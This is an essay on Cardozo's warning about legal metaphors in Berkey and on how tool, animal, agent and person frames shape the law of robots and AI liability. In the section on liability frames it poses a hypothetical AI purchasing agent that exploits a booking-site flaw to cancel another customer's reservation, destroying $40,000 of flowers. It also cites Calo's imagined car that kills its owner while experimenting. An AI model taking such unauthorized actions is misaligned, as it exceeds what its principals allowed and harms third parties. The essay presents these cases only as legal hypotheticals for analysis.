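# Cardozo's Warning About Metaphors in Law and Its Application to AI

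## What did Cardozo decide in Berkey, and what did he warn against?

Benjamin Cardozo warned about metaphors in *Berkey v. Third Avenue Railway Co* (Cardozo, 1926), a lawsuit over a streetcar accident in New York. He was then a judge on the Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, and later joined the US Supreme Court. The Court of Appeals had to decide whether a railway company must pay for an injury on a line belonging to its subsidiary, a separate company whose shares it owned. Judges tended to discuss such questions in figures of speech, a habit Cardozo distrusted. "Metaphors in law are to be narrowly watched," he wrote, because they begin by liberating thought but "end often by enslaving it."

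A metaphor describes one thing as if it were another. For example, lawyers speak of "piercing the corporate veil" when a court makes a company's owner liable for the company's debts or wrongs despite their legal separation. An analogy is an argument that because two things are alike in some respects, the law should treat them alike. In practice, lawyers shift between the two. The *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law* (2023) describes both as central to legal rhetoric because they help identify similarities and differences between cases, but adds that metaphors can also simplify and distort.

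People who write about AI care about Cardozo's warning because most lawyers know the technology only through comparisons. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…* surveys 55 analogies for AI and cases in which the choice of analogy affected internet policy and AI law. Some comparisons become a fixed frame, the category through which a lawyer or judge sees an AI system, such as a tool, an animal, an agent or a person.

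Smit (2026), in *Metaphors we judge (AI) by*, gives an example from copyright law. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), a group of authors sued the AI company Anthropic for training its model Claude on their books without permission. Their lawyer argued that this was like using the books to train a person to read and write. Judge Alsup used the comparison against them, reasoning that nobody pays each time they recall a book from memory and that the authors might as well complain about schoolchildren learning to write well. The authors lost on the training question. Alsup might have reached the same result another way, but much of his reasoning relied on comparing Claude to a human learner.

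Smit distinguishes metaphors of this sort from legal fictions, which lawyers adopt knowing they are untrue. When copyright law treats an employer as the author of an employee's work, nobody thinks the employer wrote it. With a metaphor, people may forget that the description isn't literal. People use both to describe corporations. The law makes a corporation a legal person, which *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) defines as an entity capable of holding rights and duties before the law. That status is technical, but people can easily start talking as if the company had a body, a life or a mask.

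### The accident and the two companies

On October 4, 1916, Minnie Berkey took a streetcar from the Fort Lee ferry toward Columbia University. As she got off at Broadway and 117th Street, she stepped into an unlit excavation and hurt herself. On appeal, nobody contested the negligence, and the parties argued over which company was liable for it.

The franchise, the legal right to run cars on that route, belonged to the Forty-second Street, Manhattanville and St. Nicholas Avenue Railway Company. Berkey sued that company's parent, the Third Avenue Railway Company. Each company was a legal person and ordinarily bore its own debts, and all the judges agreed that owning a subsidiary's stock does not by itself make the parent liable. Berkey therefore had to prove that the parent was really running the whole network behind a screen of subsidiaries.

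Berkey could point to many ties between the two companies. The parent owned about 99 percent of the subsidiary's stock. The two companies had the same president, treasurer, general manager and lawyers, and nearly the same directors. The parent had lent the subsidiary more than $6.4 million for construction. It also bought the cars and leased them to the subsidiary by the day. Every car on the network bore the words "Third Avenue System."

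Cardozo set other facts against these. The subsidiary had held its franchise since 1884, and nothing in the record showed that the parent had created it. The subsidiary put its fares into its own bank account and paid its motormen and conductors from it. Its assets were about $12.5 million, well above its liabilities. When the parent advanced money for electricity or officers' salaries, the subsidiary generally repaid it the next month. Crews stayed on their own lines, and transfer slips carried the name of the company that issued them. The subsidiary had paid many earlier injury judgments itself, so it was hardly a shell set up to leave accident victims with nobody to collect from.

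The trial court dismissed the suit. The Appellate Division, an intermediate court, thought a jury should decide the question of control and ordered a new trial. On December 31, 1926, the New York Court of Appeals voted 5 to 2 to reverse that order and restore the dismissal, so the parent company owed Berkey nothing. Cardozo refused to pierce the corporate veil, though some reference works wrongly state that he did.

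Cardozo relied on a statute as much as on the accounts. Section 54 of New York's Public Service Commissions Law voided any transfer of a street railway franchise, and any contract affecting one, unless the state's commission had approved it. Another section made violations a misdemeanor for the officers involved. Cardozo reasoned that if the parent was operating the subsidiary's line, the two companies must have agreed that it would, and that such an agreement was a crime without approval. Courts should not infer a crime from conduct that is "as compatible with innocence as with guilt," and any parent that owns the shares can be expected to share officers with its subsidiary and make it short loans. He recognized a plainer case, in which a company sends its own cars and men over another's route. That company is liable for what they do, even if it had no right to be there.

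It is uncomfortable that Berkey lost partly because the arrangement she alleged would have been illegal under a statute that Cardozo himself read as protecting passengers. He answered that passengers as a group need solvent railways, and that a company that takes on other companies' lines without supervision may fail. That reasoning explains the statute, but it is less obvious why it should decide who pays one injured passenger.

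### The passage on metaphor

Cardozo discussed metaphor near the end of the opinion, after resolving most of the case on the evidence and the statute. He wrote that the relation between parent and subsidiary was "still enveloped in the mists of metaphor." After his famous warning about metaphors, he gave an example. Judges sometimes say that they will ignore the corporate entity when a parent runs a business through a subsidiary that is only an "alias" or a "dummy." "All this is well enough," he wrote, provided the vividness of these words does not make judges forget that "the essential term to be defined is the act of operation."

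An essential term is the word in a legal rule whose meaning decides the case. In Berkey, the rule made a parent company liable if it operated the line, but not if it merely owned the stock. A judge who calls the subsidiary a dummy has announced a conclusion without explaining which of the parent's acts counted as operating the line. The judge can find in the record who hired the motormen and whose money paid their wages, but can't find whether the subsidiary was a dummy without first translating that word into facts of this kind.

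Cardozo said a court should first ask whether the subsidiary is the parent's agent under the ordinary law of agency. An agent acts for a principal and under the principal's control. *AI Agents are not ready*, which doubts how well agency law fits AI systems, lists three elements: the principal shows that the agent is to act on its behalf, the agent consents, and the principal keeps a right of control. A parent's "dominion may be so complete, interference so obtrusive," Cardozo wrote, that by the general rules of agency the parent is the principal and the subsidiary its agent. He did not find that degree of control in the Third Avenue company's dealings.

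Where control falls short of agency, he said, courts must apply "the tests of honesty and justice." They may then disregard the separation between companies to protect an accepted public policy, for instance when a business has split itself in two to "work a fraud upon the law." He saw no such abuse here either. He thought the public policy behind section 54 was a reason to keep the two companies apart, since treating them as one would mix the liabilities that the legislature had tried to separate.

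The passage allows a judge to use a metaphor as long as he can also identify the legal term it stands for and the facts that satisfy that term. Cardozo could hardly have banned metaphor consistently, since the mists and enslavement he warns of are metaphors too, and elsewhere in the opinion he credits the subsidiary with a "separate life" and enough property to maintain it. Some critics go further and hold that all thought is metaphorical.

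A weakness of Cardozo's method is that he insisted someone must define "operation" but never quite defined it himself. He described circumstances that would prove it and found them missing. The phrase "honesty and justice" is also not much more exact than "dummy." But his approach does put the reasons in the open, where colleagues can dispute them, as one did in this case.

### Crane's dissent and the motion of 1927

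Judge Crane dissented, joined by Judge Pound. He started from *Davis v. Alexander*, a recent US Supreme Court decision under which a railroad that actually controls another and operates both as a single system is liable for the other's negligence. Crane thought that whether a parent had gone that far was largely a question of degree, and that this parent had gone about as far as one could.

Much of Crane's dissent recounts testimony. The parent's general manager was in charge of the superintendents who controlled the crews. Motormen and conductors from the whole network trained at one central school, and a single purchasing agent bought for everybody. The subsidiary's own engineer conceded on the stand that its annual report described the road as "operated jointly" with the parent. Cardozo had stressed that the wages came out of the subsidiary's account. That is compatible with the facts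 Crane stressed, that the paymaster who handed out the wages drew his own pay from the parent and that the treasurer who signed the checks served both companies.

Crane thought "mere bookkeeping entries" could not change any of this. In operation and control the Third Avenue company, he wrote, "was the Forty-second Street Railway Company." He would have let the new trial go ahead. He did not discuss section 54, and the opinions differ mainly on this point. Crane took "operation" to be a fact about who was running the railway from day to day, while Cardozo took it to be a legal relation that could exist only if the two companies had agreed to it, and section 54 applied to such an agreement. Cardozo also read *Davis* more narrowly. The jury in that case had to find that the two railroads pooled their receipts and used engines, cars and crews indiscriminately, and no law had forbidden the arrangement.

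Berkey's lawyers asked the court to reconsider, challenging this link between operation and agreement. They argued that a parent that gives orders and a subsidiary that submits to them can change who operates a line without making any contract, so the statute did not apply. In *Berkey v. Third Avenue Railway Company*, Cardozo (1927), by then Chief Judge, denied the request on March 1. He reasoned that a company that uses another's route does so as a partner in the venture, as a principal or at least as a licensee, and that nobody enters those relations against his will. Section 54 would be worth little if companies could avoid it by doing what it forbade without signing an agreement.

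Cardozo conceded that a parent that operates a subsidiary's business, "legally or illegally," takes on the resulting liabilities. The problem with the plaintiff's argument, "now as before," was its "failure to inform us what the act of operation means." Crane and Pound concurred in the result, so no judge voted to reopen the case.

Cardozo thus put the burden of definition on the side that wanted to disregard the corporate form, though he could have put it on the other side. Lawyers also call two corporations separate and then stop examining what that means, and a judge in Crane's position might fairly have asked the company what its subsidiary's "separate life" consisted of, apart from a ledger. Cardozo ruled for the company, but his warning would have fit equally well in an opinion for Berkey, because watching a metaphor helps a judge identify the disputed term without determining which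 side should win.

### From street railways to a general maxim

Later judges and scholars applied Cardozo's warning outside corporate law. *Failed Constitutional Metaphors* (Sirico, 2011) treats it as a caution for constitutional law generally and pairs it with Cardozo's remark elsewhere that a metaphor is "a shifting test" for measuring degrees of guilt when a life depends on the answer.

Sirico discusses the "wall of separation between church and State," a phrase that the US Supreme Court borrowed from an 1802 letter by Thomas Jefferson to explain the constitutional ban on establishing a religion. Dissenting in *Wallace v. Jaffree*, Rehnquist (1985) quoted Cardozo and urged the Court to abandon the wall metaphor "frankly and explicitly." He thought it rested on bad history and had not helped anyone decide cases. Under the Court's rulings, for example, a state could lend religious schools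 a geography textbook containing maps of the United States but could not lend them the maps on their own. On his reading, the drafters had meant to prevent a national church and government preference among sects, and he wanted judges to return to that purpose. Sirico agrees that the metaphor has served badly but doubts that there is a workable test to replace it. In *Berkey*, by contrast, the legal rule already contained a plainer word that judges could return to.

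Breyer's (1998) dissent in *Phillips v. Washington Legal Foundation*, which three other justices joined, is closer to Cardozo's own practice. Texas lawyers often held small sums for clients for short periods, and federal tax and banking rules meant that this money could not normally earn interest. The state required lawyers to pool it in special accounts that did earn interest, and gave the interest to groups representing people on low incomes. The Court had to decide whether that interest belonged to the clients. The majority relied on an old rule that "interest follows principal," the principal being the sum deposited. Breyer answered that the rule grew up around money that could earn interest for whoever held it, and that repeating the rule could not settle a case about money that would otherwise earn none. He cited Cardozo here, although "interest follows principal" is more a slogan than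 a metaphor.

Breyer then offered better comparisons. When the government takes land, it pays for what the owner has lost, not for the value that a new highway adds. When it takes rights in a river to build a dam, it pays for those rights, not for the electricity. He preferred these analogies because they addressed the fact that mattered in the case, which was that there would have been no interest to own without the state's program.

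## How did the warning come into the law of robots and AI?

The warning reached the law of robots largely through internet law, where judges had to apply old rules to new technology. Many of the disputes concerned the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects people against unreasonable searches by the government. Calo (2016), in *Robots as Legal Metaphors*, describes how the Department of Justice argued that an email was like a postcard. Anyone who handles a postcard can read it, so the sender cannot reasonably expect privacy. A letter gets more protection because someone has to open it to read it. Some courts accepted the postcard comparison at face value and gave email less protection, but the argument did not always succeed.

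Judges had faced a similar problem with the telephone. In *Olmstead v. United States* (1928), the Supreme Court held that federal agents who tapped a bootlegging ring's phone lines had not carried out a search, because they had not trespassed on the defendants' property. Chief Justice Taft reasoned that the wires were no more part of a person's house than the highways they ran along. Justice Brandeis, dissenting, compared a phone call to a sealed letter. In *Katz v. United States* (1967), where FBI agents had attached a listening device to the outside of a public phone booth, the Court abandoned the requirement of physical intrusion and ruled that the Fourth Amendment protects people rather than places. The majority mostly went back to the question of what the amendment protects instead of finding a better comparison, which is close to what Cardozo had asked of judges in *Berkey*.

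Sometimes the choice of comparison is harder to notice. Calo cites a puzzle from the law professor Orin Kerr. Police with a warrant to search a house find a computer showing the suspect's online bank account. If they think of the internet as a virtual world seen through a window, they may feel free to click further, since the warrant already lets them into the house. If they think of it as a network of machines, they may see the next click as fetching records from somewhere else, which may require a second warrant. Encryption raises the same difficulty, because a judge who pictures it as a car carrying messages will probably give it less constitutional protection than one who pictures it as a language.

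*Gore, Gibson, and Goldsmith* (2002) concludes that internet metaphors "constrained and determined" the development of the field. "Determined" seems too strong, given the mixed results on email and the Court's change of mind about wiretaps, though that change took 39 years, from *Olmstead* to *Katz*.

### Richards and Smart on robots

Neil Richards, a law professor, and William Smart, a roboticist, applied this history to robots in "How Should the Law Think About Robots?", a 2013 draft that became a chapter of the book *Robot Law* in 2016. They wrote that the law almost always treats a new technology as "merely a new form of something else," a line quoted in Crootof's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Limits of Analogy* (2018). They feared that choosing the wrong comparison could do great damage and wanted lawyers to think about the choice before many cases arose. Herbert Burkert, who reviewed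 the draft for the online journal Jotwell, condensed their message to "Beware of Metaphors." He admired the article partly because it paused there instead of going on to list legal problems.

Their warning is the same as Cardozo's, and they support it with the experience of internet law. In *Re-embodying Law*, Winter cites Cardozo and Charles Evans Hughes as judges who worried about the distortions that metaphors cause, though Winter is discussing law in general there, not machines.

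Richards and Smart define a robot as a "non-biological autonomous agent," meaning a constructed system that shows both physical and mental agency but isn't alive. This definition covers self-driving cars and robot vacuum cleaners but seems to leave out chatbots, which have no physical agency.

They most wanted lawyers to reject the metaphor that robots are "just like people." They call this mistake the Android Fallacy, and it includes the belief that a robot with a human shape differs in some meaningful way from one without. Burkert explains that they thought it dangerous because the more a robot looks and behaves like a human being, the more inclined people are to credit it with free will, and the less responsibility they then assign to its designers. For example, if a hospital hoist drops a patient, people will ask who built and maintained it, but if the hoist has a face and a voice, they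 may start to treat the drop as the hoist's own choice.

Even a robot without a face can have this effect. Open Rights Group's 2012 article *A really fancy hammer with a gun* gives Smart and Richards's explanation. A robot's sensors detect differences that people miss, such as half a degree of temperature or a slight change in the light, so the robot may respond differently to two situations that look identical to a bystander. Its behavior then looks capricious, and the bystander begins to credit it with the moral agency that criminal guilt requires.

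The way engineers talk encourages the mistake. A Slashdot post, *How Should the Law Think About Robots?*, quotes the draft's complaint that researchers call cameras "eyes" and describe robots as "scared" of obstacles. In a companion paper for engineers, *How the law will think about robots (and why you should care)*, Smart and Richards (2015) urged them to choose their metaphors carefully when they speak to lawmakers, few of whom know much about robotics.

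According to Calo, Richards and Smart concluded that courts should characterize robots as programmable tools. Smart had put it more bluntly in 2012, when he said that even sophisticated, autonomous robots "are always going to be toasters" and that he was wary of thinking of them as anything but "a really, really fancy hammer." In the more cautious passage on Slashdot, robots are tools and will remain so "for many years."

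### Is "tool" a metaphor too?

Richards and Smart replace one metaphor with another when they ask courts to think of robots as tools, like hammers. They could reply that "tool" is a literal description, since people build robots and use them to do jobs, and that is fair for an arm that welds car doors. But the comparison with a hammer fits oddly with their own definition of robots as autonomous agents, because a hammer can't sense its surroundings or select its next action, the abilities that the definition treats as distinctive.

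The two positions are compatible if "agent" is a roboticist's word for a machine that senses and acts, and "tool" means that some human must answer for whatever the machine does. But on this reading, "tool" has the same defect as "dummy" in *Berkey*, and it does not even identify which human is responsible. In *The Path of Robotics Law*, Balkin (2015) lists the owner, the operator, the retailer, the hardware designer, the designer of the operating system and the programmers as possible defendants, and says there are others. Richards and Smart acknowledge part of this difficulty in their draft, where they concede that as a robot becomes more autonomous, people find it harder to connect their commands with what the machine did.

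Even a regulator who agrees that a robot is a tool has to decide what kind. In Calo's example, the Federal Aviation Administration classed delivery drones as "aircraft," which severely limited their use at the time. He notes that the agency would have had no jurisdiction if it had compared them to carrier pigeons. The Food and Drug Administration compared surgical robots to laparoscopic (keyhole) surgery, which sped up their approval. Later incident reports indicated that the robots could go wrong in ways that keyhole surgery generally does not.

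Richards and Smart made the tool claim about the robots of 2013 to 2016. AI agents have since made it harder to defend. They pursue a task through their own series of actions, and O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Law-Following AI* that they are increasingly capable of acts that would be illegal if a human did them. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) expects such systems to become "de facto subjects of law."

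### What judges mean by "robot"

Richards and Smart worried that lawyers would see robots as too human. Calo found that American judges usually see them the opposite way. He searched a legal database for the word "robot" in headnotes, the short summaries that lawyers write for published decisions, and set aside the cases about actual robots. In the rest, judges almost always used the word for a person without discretion or a will of his own.

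In 1973, the Alabama Supreme Court rejected a murder defendant's complaint about the trial judge's facial expressions, saying that a judge is not "an automaton or a robot." Judges have also disbelieved asylum seekers whose testimony sounded robotic, and Calo objects that the label tends to be applied to people whom society already marginalizes. In a 1950 Missouri case, a girl who did not know how to drive crashed a Jeep while following her date's directions. The court upheld the jury's verdict in her favor, reasoning that she had controlled the Jeep as a robot would and that her date was really the driver.

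One of Calo's corporate examples involves piercing the corporate veil, the same issue as in *Berkey*, where Cardozo complained about the terms "alias" and "dummy." Sixty-four years later, in *Culbreth v. Amosa* (1990), a federal appeals court said a plaintiff must show that the controlled company acted "robot-like," in "mechanical response" to the controller's "pressure on its buttons." The robot metaphor does at least direct attention to control.

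Judges treated real robots in much the same way. In 1987, a Maryland court had to decide whether the mechanical singing animals at Chuck E. Cheese restaurants triggered a tax on food served with a performance. It held that they did not, because a pre-programmed robot has no skill and leaves no room for "spontaneous human flaw." The judges thought the animals were most like an embellished jukebox.

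Calo accepts that this picture suited most of the robots judges had seen, but by 2016 he considered it increasingly outdated. Robots could already solve problems in ways their programmers had not foreseen, which he calls emergent behavior. Amazon's warehouse system, for instance, might shelve a Harry Potter book beside children's toothpaste because the same customers tended to order both. He also imagines a car that experiments with saving energy, starts its own engine in a closed garage to recharge the battery, and kills its owner with carbon monoxide. Nobody intended the death, and a court might doubt that anyone could have foreseen it. A judge who assumes that robots only follow instructions will look for the person who gave the instruction, even though there may be no such person.

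Calo's evidence has limits. He concedes that headnotes are an imperfect guide to judges' reasoning, and a judge who says she is not a robot isn't offering a theory of robotics. But his findings complicate the case for calling robots tools. If judges already think of a robot as a thing that somebody else controls, calling it a tool reinforces that view, including the part that Calo thinks is out of date. In defense of Richards and Smart, those judges had been dealing with singing puppets and remote-controlled submarines, so they had little occasion to commit the Android Fallacy.

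### People, animals and objects by turns

Balkin's essay replied to Calo rather than to Richards and Smart. Calo had argued in *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw* (2015) that the "essential qualities" of robotics would shape the legal debate. He meant that robots can do physical harm, behave in unexpected ways and feel to people like social actors. Balkin answered that technologies have no essential qualities apart from how people use them. Thirty years earlier, he wrote, people might have said that the essence of a cell phone was making calls away from home. Balkin did not mention Cardozo but took this approach from Oliver Wendell Holmes, who distrusted fixed essences in legal concepts. Balkin's objection applies even more strongly to Smart's remark that robots will always be toasters.

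Balkin argues that people treat robots as substitutes for humans or animals only in some respects, so they may treat a robot as a person or an animal for one purpose and as an object for another. Soldiers mourn a bomb-disposal robot as a comrade, while the government that sent it may have chosen a robot because losing one reduces political support less than a soldier's death would. Balkin expects people to exploit this flexibility by claiming credit for what their robots create and stressing a robot's unpredictability when it does harm. His view of responsibility is fairly close to that of Richards and Smart, since he thinks the main legal question for now is how to divide rights and duties among human beings.

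Kate Darling, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, raises a different difficulty for the Android Fallacy. She argues that people's reactions to robots may themselves matter to the law. Lawmakers could protect social robots from abuse because people respond to them as if they were alive, which she compares to the purpose behind laws against cruelty to animals. A legislator could accept that argument while believing that the robot feels nothing, so it doesn't rest on the mistake that Richards and Smart describe. Better public understanding of robots might not remove the issue either. Prescott, in *Robots are not just tools*, cites evidence that people treat robots as more than tools even when they are obviously machines. Such laws risk strengthening this reaction and making it easier for designers to shift blame onto the machine.

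Crootof studied autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets on their own, and found that both sides of the debate over a ban switched between treating them as weapons and treating them as combatants, as it suited them. Campaigners for a ban objected that "killer robots" could not feel mercy, as if they were soldiers, but then pointed to earlier bans on weapons. Their opponents said that these were only weapons, but then praised them for never getting tired or wanting revenge. The two categories have different legal tests. Under the law of weapons, a commander must be able to use the device lawfully, for example by aiming it only at military targets. Under the law of combatants, the fighter must tell soldiers from civilians, so the same machine could pass the first test and fail the second.

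Crootof accepts that a comparison may change with the legal question. A self-driving truck may reasonably count as a vehicle under the speed limit and as a driver when a court decides who pays for a crash, if someone explains why each comparison suits the question. But she thinks every available comparison for autonomous weapons is misleading. "Weapon" understates their independence, while "soldier," "child soldier" and "animal" overstate it, since an operator or a hacker can take full control of the machine. She therefore wants new rules, including standards for testing weapons that learn in the field. Crootof and Ard (2021), in *Structuring Techlaw*, add that lawyers who stretch an old rule by analogy should state their reasons and re-examine the choice regularly.

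Even new rules need terminology, and Crootof admits that her own term, "autonomous weapon system," encourages comparison to weapons. She kept it for consistency with other writers but suggested that "autonomous agent" might be better. Richards and Smart had defined a robot in almost exactly those terms before they called it a tool.

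## What changes when the law treats an AI system as a tool, an animal, an agent or a person?

The choice of frame matters most when an AI system harms someone who had no connection to the system. Suppose a restaurant chain in California buys an AI purchasing agent from a software developer. The chain tells the agent to order fish and book available space in a refrigerated warehouse. The warehouse is full, but the agent finds a flaw in the booking site that lets it cancel other customers' reservations, and it cancels a florist's. Warehouse staff move her flowers to the loading dock, where $40,000 worth of them wilt. The chain never told the agent to touch anyone else's booking, and the florist has never heard of the chain or the developer.

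### Tool

If the law treats the agent as a tool, the florist has to show that somebody used it carelessly or built it badly. Her claim against the chain is for negligence. The California Senate Judiciary Committee summarizes the state's general rule as making people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of "ordinary care or skill" in managing their property. She would have to prove that a careful business would have taken more precautions, such as having a manager approve changes to bookings, and that these would have saved the flowers.

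Her claim against the developer is for a defective product. Liability is strict, meaning the developer can have to pay even without fault, so she need not prove that it was careless. She does have to connect her loss to the product's design or to a missing warning. In California, once she shows that the design caused the harm, the developer can still avoid liability by proving that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. It may also argue that software isn't a product, and courts have disagreed on this.

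Plaintiffs usually combine these claims. Jane Doe's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI, over the chatbot model GPT-4o, pleads negligence, defective design and failure to warn. It also pleads negligent entrustment, a claim more familiar from cases where someone lends a car to a driver they know is dangerous.

The best argument for treating an AI system as a tool is that responsibility stays with people who can change the product or the way they use it. California reinforced this in January 2026 with section 1714.46 of its Civil Code, which bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system "autonomously caused the harm." The defendant may still dispute causation and foreseeability and point to other people's fault. The restaurant chain therefore cannot argue that the agent acted on its own, but it can say that nobody could have foreseen what the agent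 did, which is a more precise version of much the same argument. It can also blame the warehouse for leaving flowers on a dock. If the chain took sensible precautions and the developer can defend its design, the florist bears the loss.

On February 10, 2026, two federal judges considered the idea of AI as a tool when each ruled on whether a person's exchanges with a chatbot stay confidential in a lawsuit. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a woman suing for employment discrimination without a lawyer had used ChatGPT to help prepare her filings. According to the National Law Review, the defendants demanded her prompts, the chatbot's answers and her activity logs. American law protects "work product," material prepared for a lawsuit, but a party can lose the protection by disclosing the material to an adversary. Magistrate Judge Patti refused the demand. He reasoned that chatbots are "tools, not persons,"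 so typing into one doesn't disclose anything to an opponent. Paul, Weiss' *Federal Courts Reach Different Outcomes on Whether AI-Generated Materials Warrant Work Product* also quotes his worry that the opposite rule would "nullify work-product protection in nearly every modern drafting environment."

In *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Rakoff let prosecutors see a criminal defendant's exchanges with Claude. Debevoise's *Judge Rakoff Issues Written Opinion that AI-Generated Documents Are Not Protected* (2026) explains that Rakoff accepted that Heppner was preparing for litigation and later gave the documents to his lawyers. He held that attorney-client privilege did not apply because Claude is not an attorney and because the privacy policy of its developer, Anthropic, allowed the company to pass users' data to others. Perkins Coie's *Heppner and Gilbarco* notes that the work-product claim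 failed too, because Heppner had acted without direction from his lawyers. Rakoff answered the argument that a chatbot is like an online word processor by saying that using a word processor doesn't make a document privileged either.

Neither judge thought the chatbot was a person, yet they reached opposite results on work product, largely because Warner was acting as her own lawyer, while Heppner had lawyers who had not asked him to use the chatbot. The rulings also differ in scope. McGuireWoods' *Courts Begin to Address AI's Evidentiary Issues* (2026) points out that Patti did not decide any question of attorney-client privilege. The label "tool" mattered most in *Warner*, but it also obscured the people who may be behind the chatbot. Patti acknowledged that ChatGPT may have "administrators somewhere in the background," and whether an opponent is likely to see the material depends partly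 on what those administrators may do with it.

### Animal

The law has long dealt with property that moves and makes choices. In most American states, a person who keeps a wild animal, such as a tiger, must pay for the physical harm it does, however careful he was. The keeper of a tame animal is strictly liable only if he knew, or had reason to know, that the animal was unusually dangerous. The Book of Exodus has a similar rule for an ox that gores people.

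If a court compared the purchasing agent to a tiger, the chain would pay. The florist would have to prove only that the chain kept the agent and that whatever counts as wildness in an agent caused her to lose the flowers. If the court compared it to a horse, she would also have to prove that the chain had reason to know that the agent interfered with other people's bookings. If she could not, she would have to prove negligence.

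Kate Darling makes the general case for comparing robots to animals in her 2021 book *The New Breed*. People have worked for thousands of years with animals that sense their surroundings and act unpredictably, and have mostly used them to supplement human abilities, not to replace people. They have also usually held owners responsible for the harm their animals cause. Darling treats the trials of pigs in medieval Europe as a warning against blaming the creature. She uses the comparison to weaken the habit of comparing robots to people, without claiming that robots are animals. She therefore agrees with Richards and Smart about the Android Fallacy, though she rejects their comparison of robots to hammers.

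The comparison to an animal appeals to the florist because the chain profits from the agent and can insure against its mistakes, while she can do little to protect herself. The comparison works less well on the question of knowledge. A horse has one temperament, which its keeper gets to know, but thousands of businesses may run copies of the same AI agent, and the developer can change its behavior overnight with an update. If one copy cancels a stranger's booking, it is unclear whether every other user then has reason to know of the danger, and whether that knowledge still counts once a new version is released. The developer is likely to know more about the agent's tendencies than the chain does, but the chain looks more like the keeper. Nobody designs a tiger, so animal law also has no good equivalent of the claim against a manufacturer.

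The rule also covers only physical harm, and American courts usually reject negligence and product claims for purely financial losses too. The florist's wilted flowers count as physical harm, which helps her claim. If the agent had only lost her a $40,000 contract, she would have had trouble recovering the loss under either the tool frame or the animal frame.

### Agent

An employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. If the law treated the purchasing agent as an employee, the florist could make the chain pay by proving that the agent worked under the chain's control and wronged her within the scope of its job.

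The chain could not escape liability merely by showing that the agent exceeded its instructions. In *Limpus v. London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a bus driver with written orders not to obstruct rival buses obstructed one and overturned it. The English court still held his employer liable, because he had been doing his employer's business, even though he did it badly. Cancelling a booking to make room for the chain's fish looks similar. This is the best feature of the agent frame, since a company that benefits when its agent shows initiative should not be able to avoid responsibility for the results by writing stricter instructions.

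Authority would matter more if the florist had dealt directly with the agent. Suppose the agent had ordered $40,000 worth of flowers that the chain did not want. She could argue apparent authority, meaning that the chain's own conduct had led her to reasonably believe that the agent was authorized to buy them. If she proved this, the chain would have to honor the order.

But an AI agent isn't an agent in law. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), the American Law Institute's influential summary of the subject, defines agency as a relationship between persons. One of its comments adds that a computer program cannot be a principal or an agent, and that programs are at present "instrumentalities of the persons who use them." Under the Restatement, then, the purchasing agent is a tool. An employer is also normally liable only if the employee committed a wrong, and it is unclear how a program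 could be careless or intend anything. One answer, from Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, is to call these systems risky agents without intentions and to judge what they do by objective standards.

In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) uses agency law more to analyze the problems AI agents raise than to decide legal disputes about them. He imagines a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website. The instruction leaves open whether the agent may use any site, when it must report back, and whether it can hand work to other agents. Lawyers have centuries of experience with such questions about humans, and Kolt uses it to identify where AI agents may go wrong, particularly when they know more than their users or have too much discretion. He doubts that the usual remedies will work for AI agents, since a business can't dock an AI agent's pay and its managers may be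 unable to follow thousands of decisions made at superhuman speed.

Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, object to applying agency law directly. They suspect that some lawyers treat AI agents as legal agents partly because programmers happened to choose the word "agent." They consider these systems "fundamentally software" and think engineers should read agency law as a list of harms to design against. For example, the warehouse could build its booking interface so that no customer's software can reach another customer's reservation. That would have kept the flowers from wilting, but it doesn't help the florist once they have.

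Judges do not always distinguish the two senses of "agent". In *Heppner*, after holding that Claude is not an attorney, Rakoff suggested that if Heppner's lawyers had told him to use it, Claude might arguably have functioned like a professional acting as a lawyer's agent. Rakoff did not need to decide the point, and his suggestion is hard to reconcile with the Restatement.

*Mobley v. Workday* avoids this difficulty. Derek Mobley says that he applied for more than a hundred jobs through Workday's screening software, and that it rejected him because of his race, age and disability. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin allowed his suit to continue on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated to it their traditional task of rejecting applicants. The alleged agent is the vendor, a corporation that can consent, be sued and pay damages, and the software is the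 tool it used. The florist might make the same argument against the developer of the purchasing agent, particularly if the developer runs the software on its own servers. But the ruling may not help her much, because it was an early one on the pleadings and rested on discrimination statutes that cover an employer's agents.

### Person

If the purchasing agent were a legal person, it would itself owe the florist the $40,000. She would have to prove that it had wronged her, and she could collect only if it had money.

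In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that American law may already allow something close to this. Someone could set up a limited liability company, put an AI system in charge of it under the operating agreement, and then withdraw, leaving the company with no human members. The best case for personhood is practical, because if the law required each AI entity to hold capital or insurance, victims could claim against that without tracing the fault through a developer, a user and many suppliers. Personhood might also help when nobody can find the human behind a system.

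The standard objection to making AI systems legal persons is that people would use them to avoid liability. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant argued this in 2017, adding that victims would be left suing something that could neither pay a judgment nor feel punished by it. Idaho, North Dakota and Utah passed laws between 2022 and 2024 that deny personhood to AI systems. These laws do not obviously stop a human owner from forming an ordinary company and letting an AI system run it, since the company is already a legal person.

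In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal had to decide whether an airline was liable for what its chatbot told a customer. The chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could buy his ticket and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. The airline's policy did not allow this, and it refused to pay. It argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to suggest that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions," which he called "a remarkable submission." He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and awarded Moffatt about C$812. Air Canada had not put its case in quite those words, and its argument would have been bad even for a human employee, since companies are generally responsible for what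 their staff tell customers.

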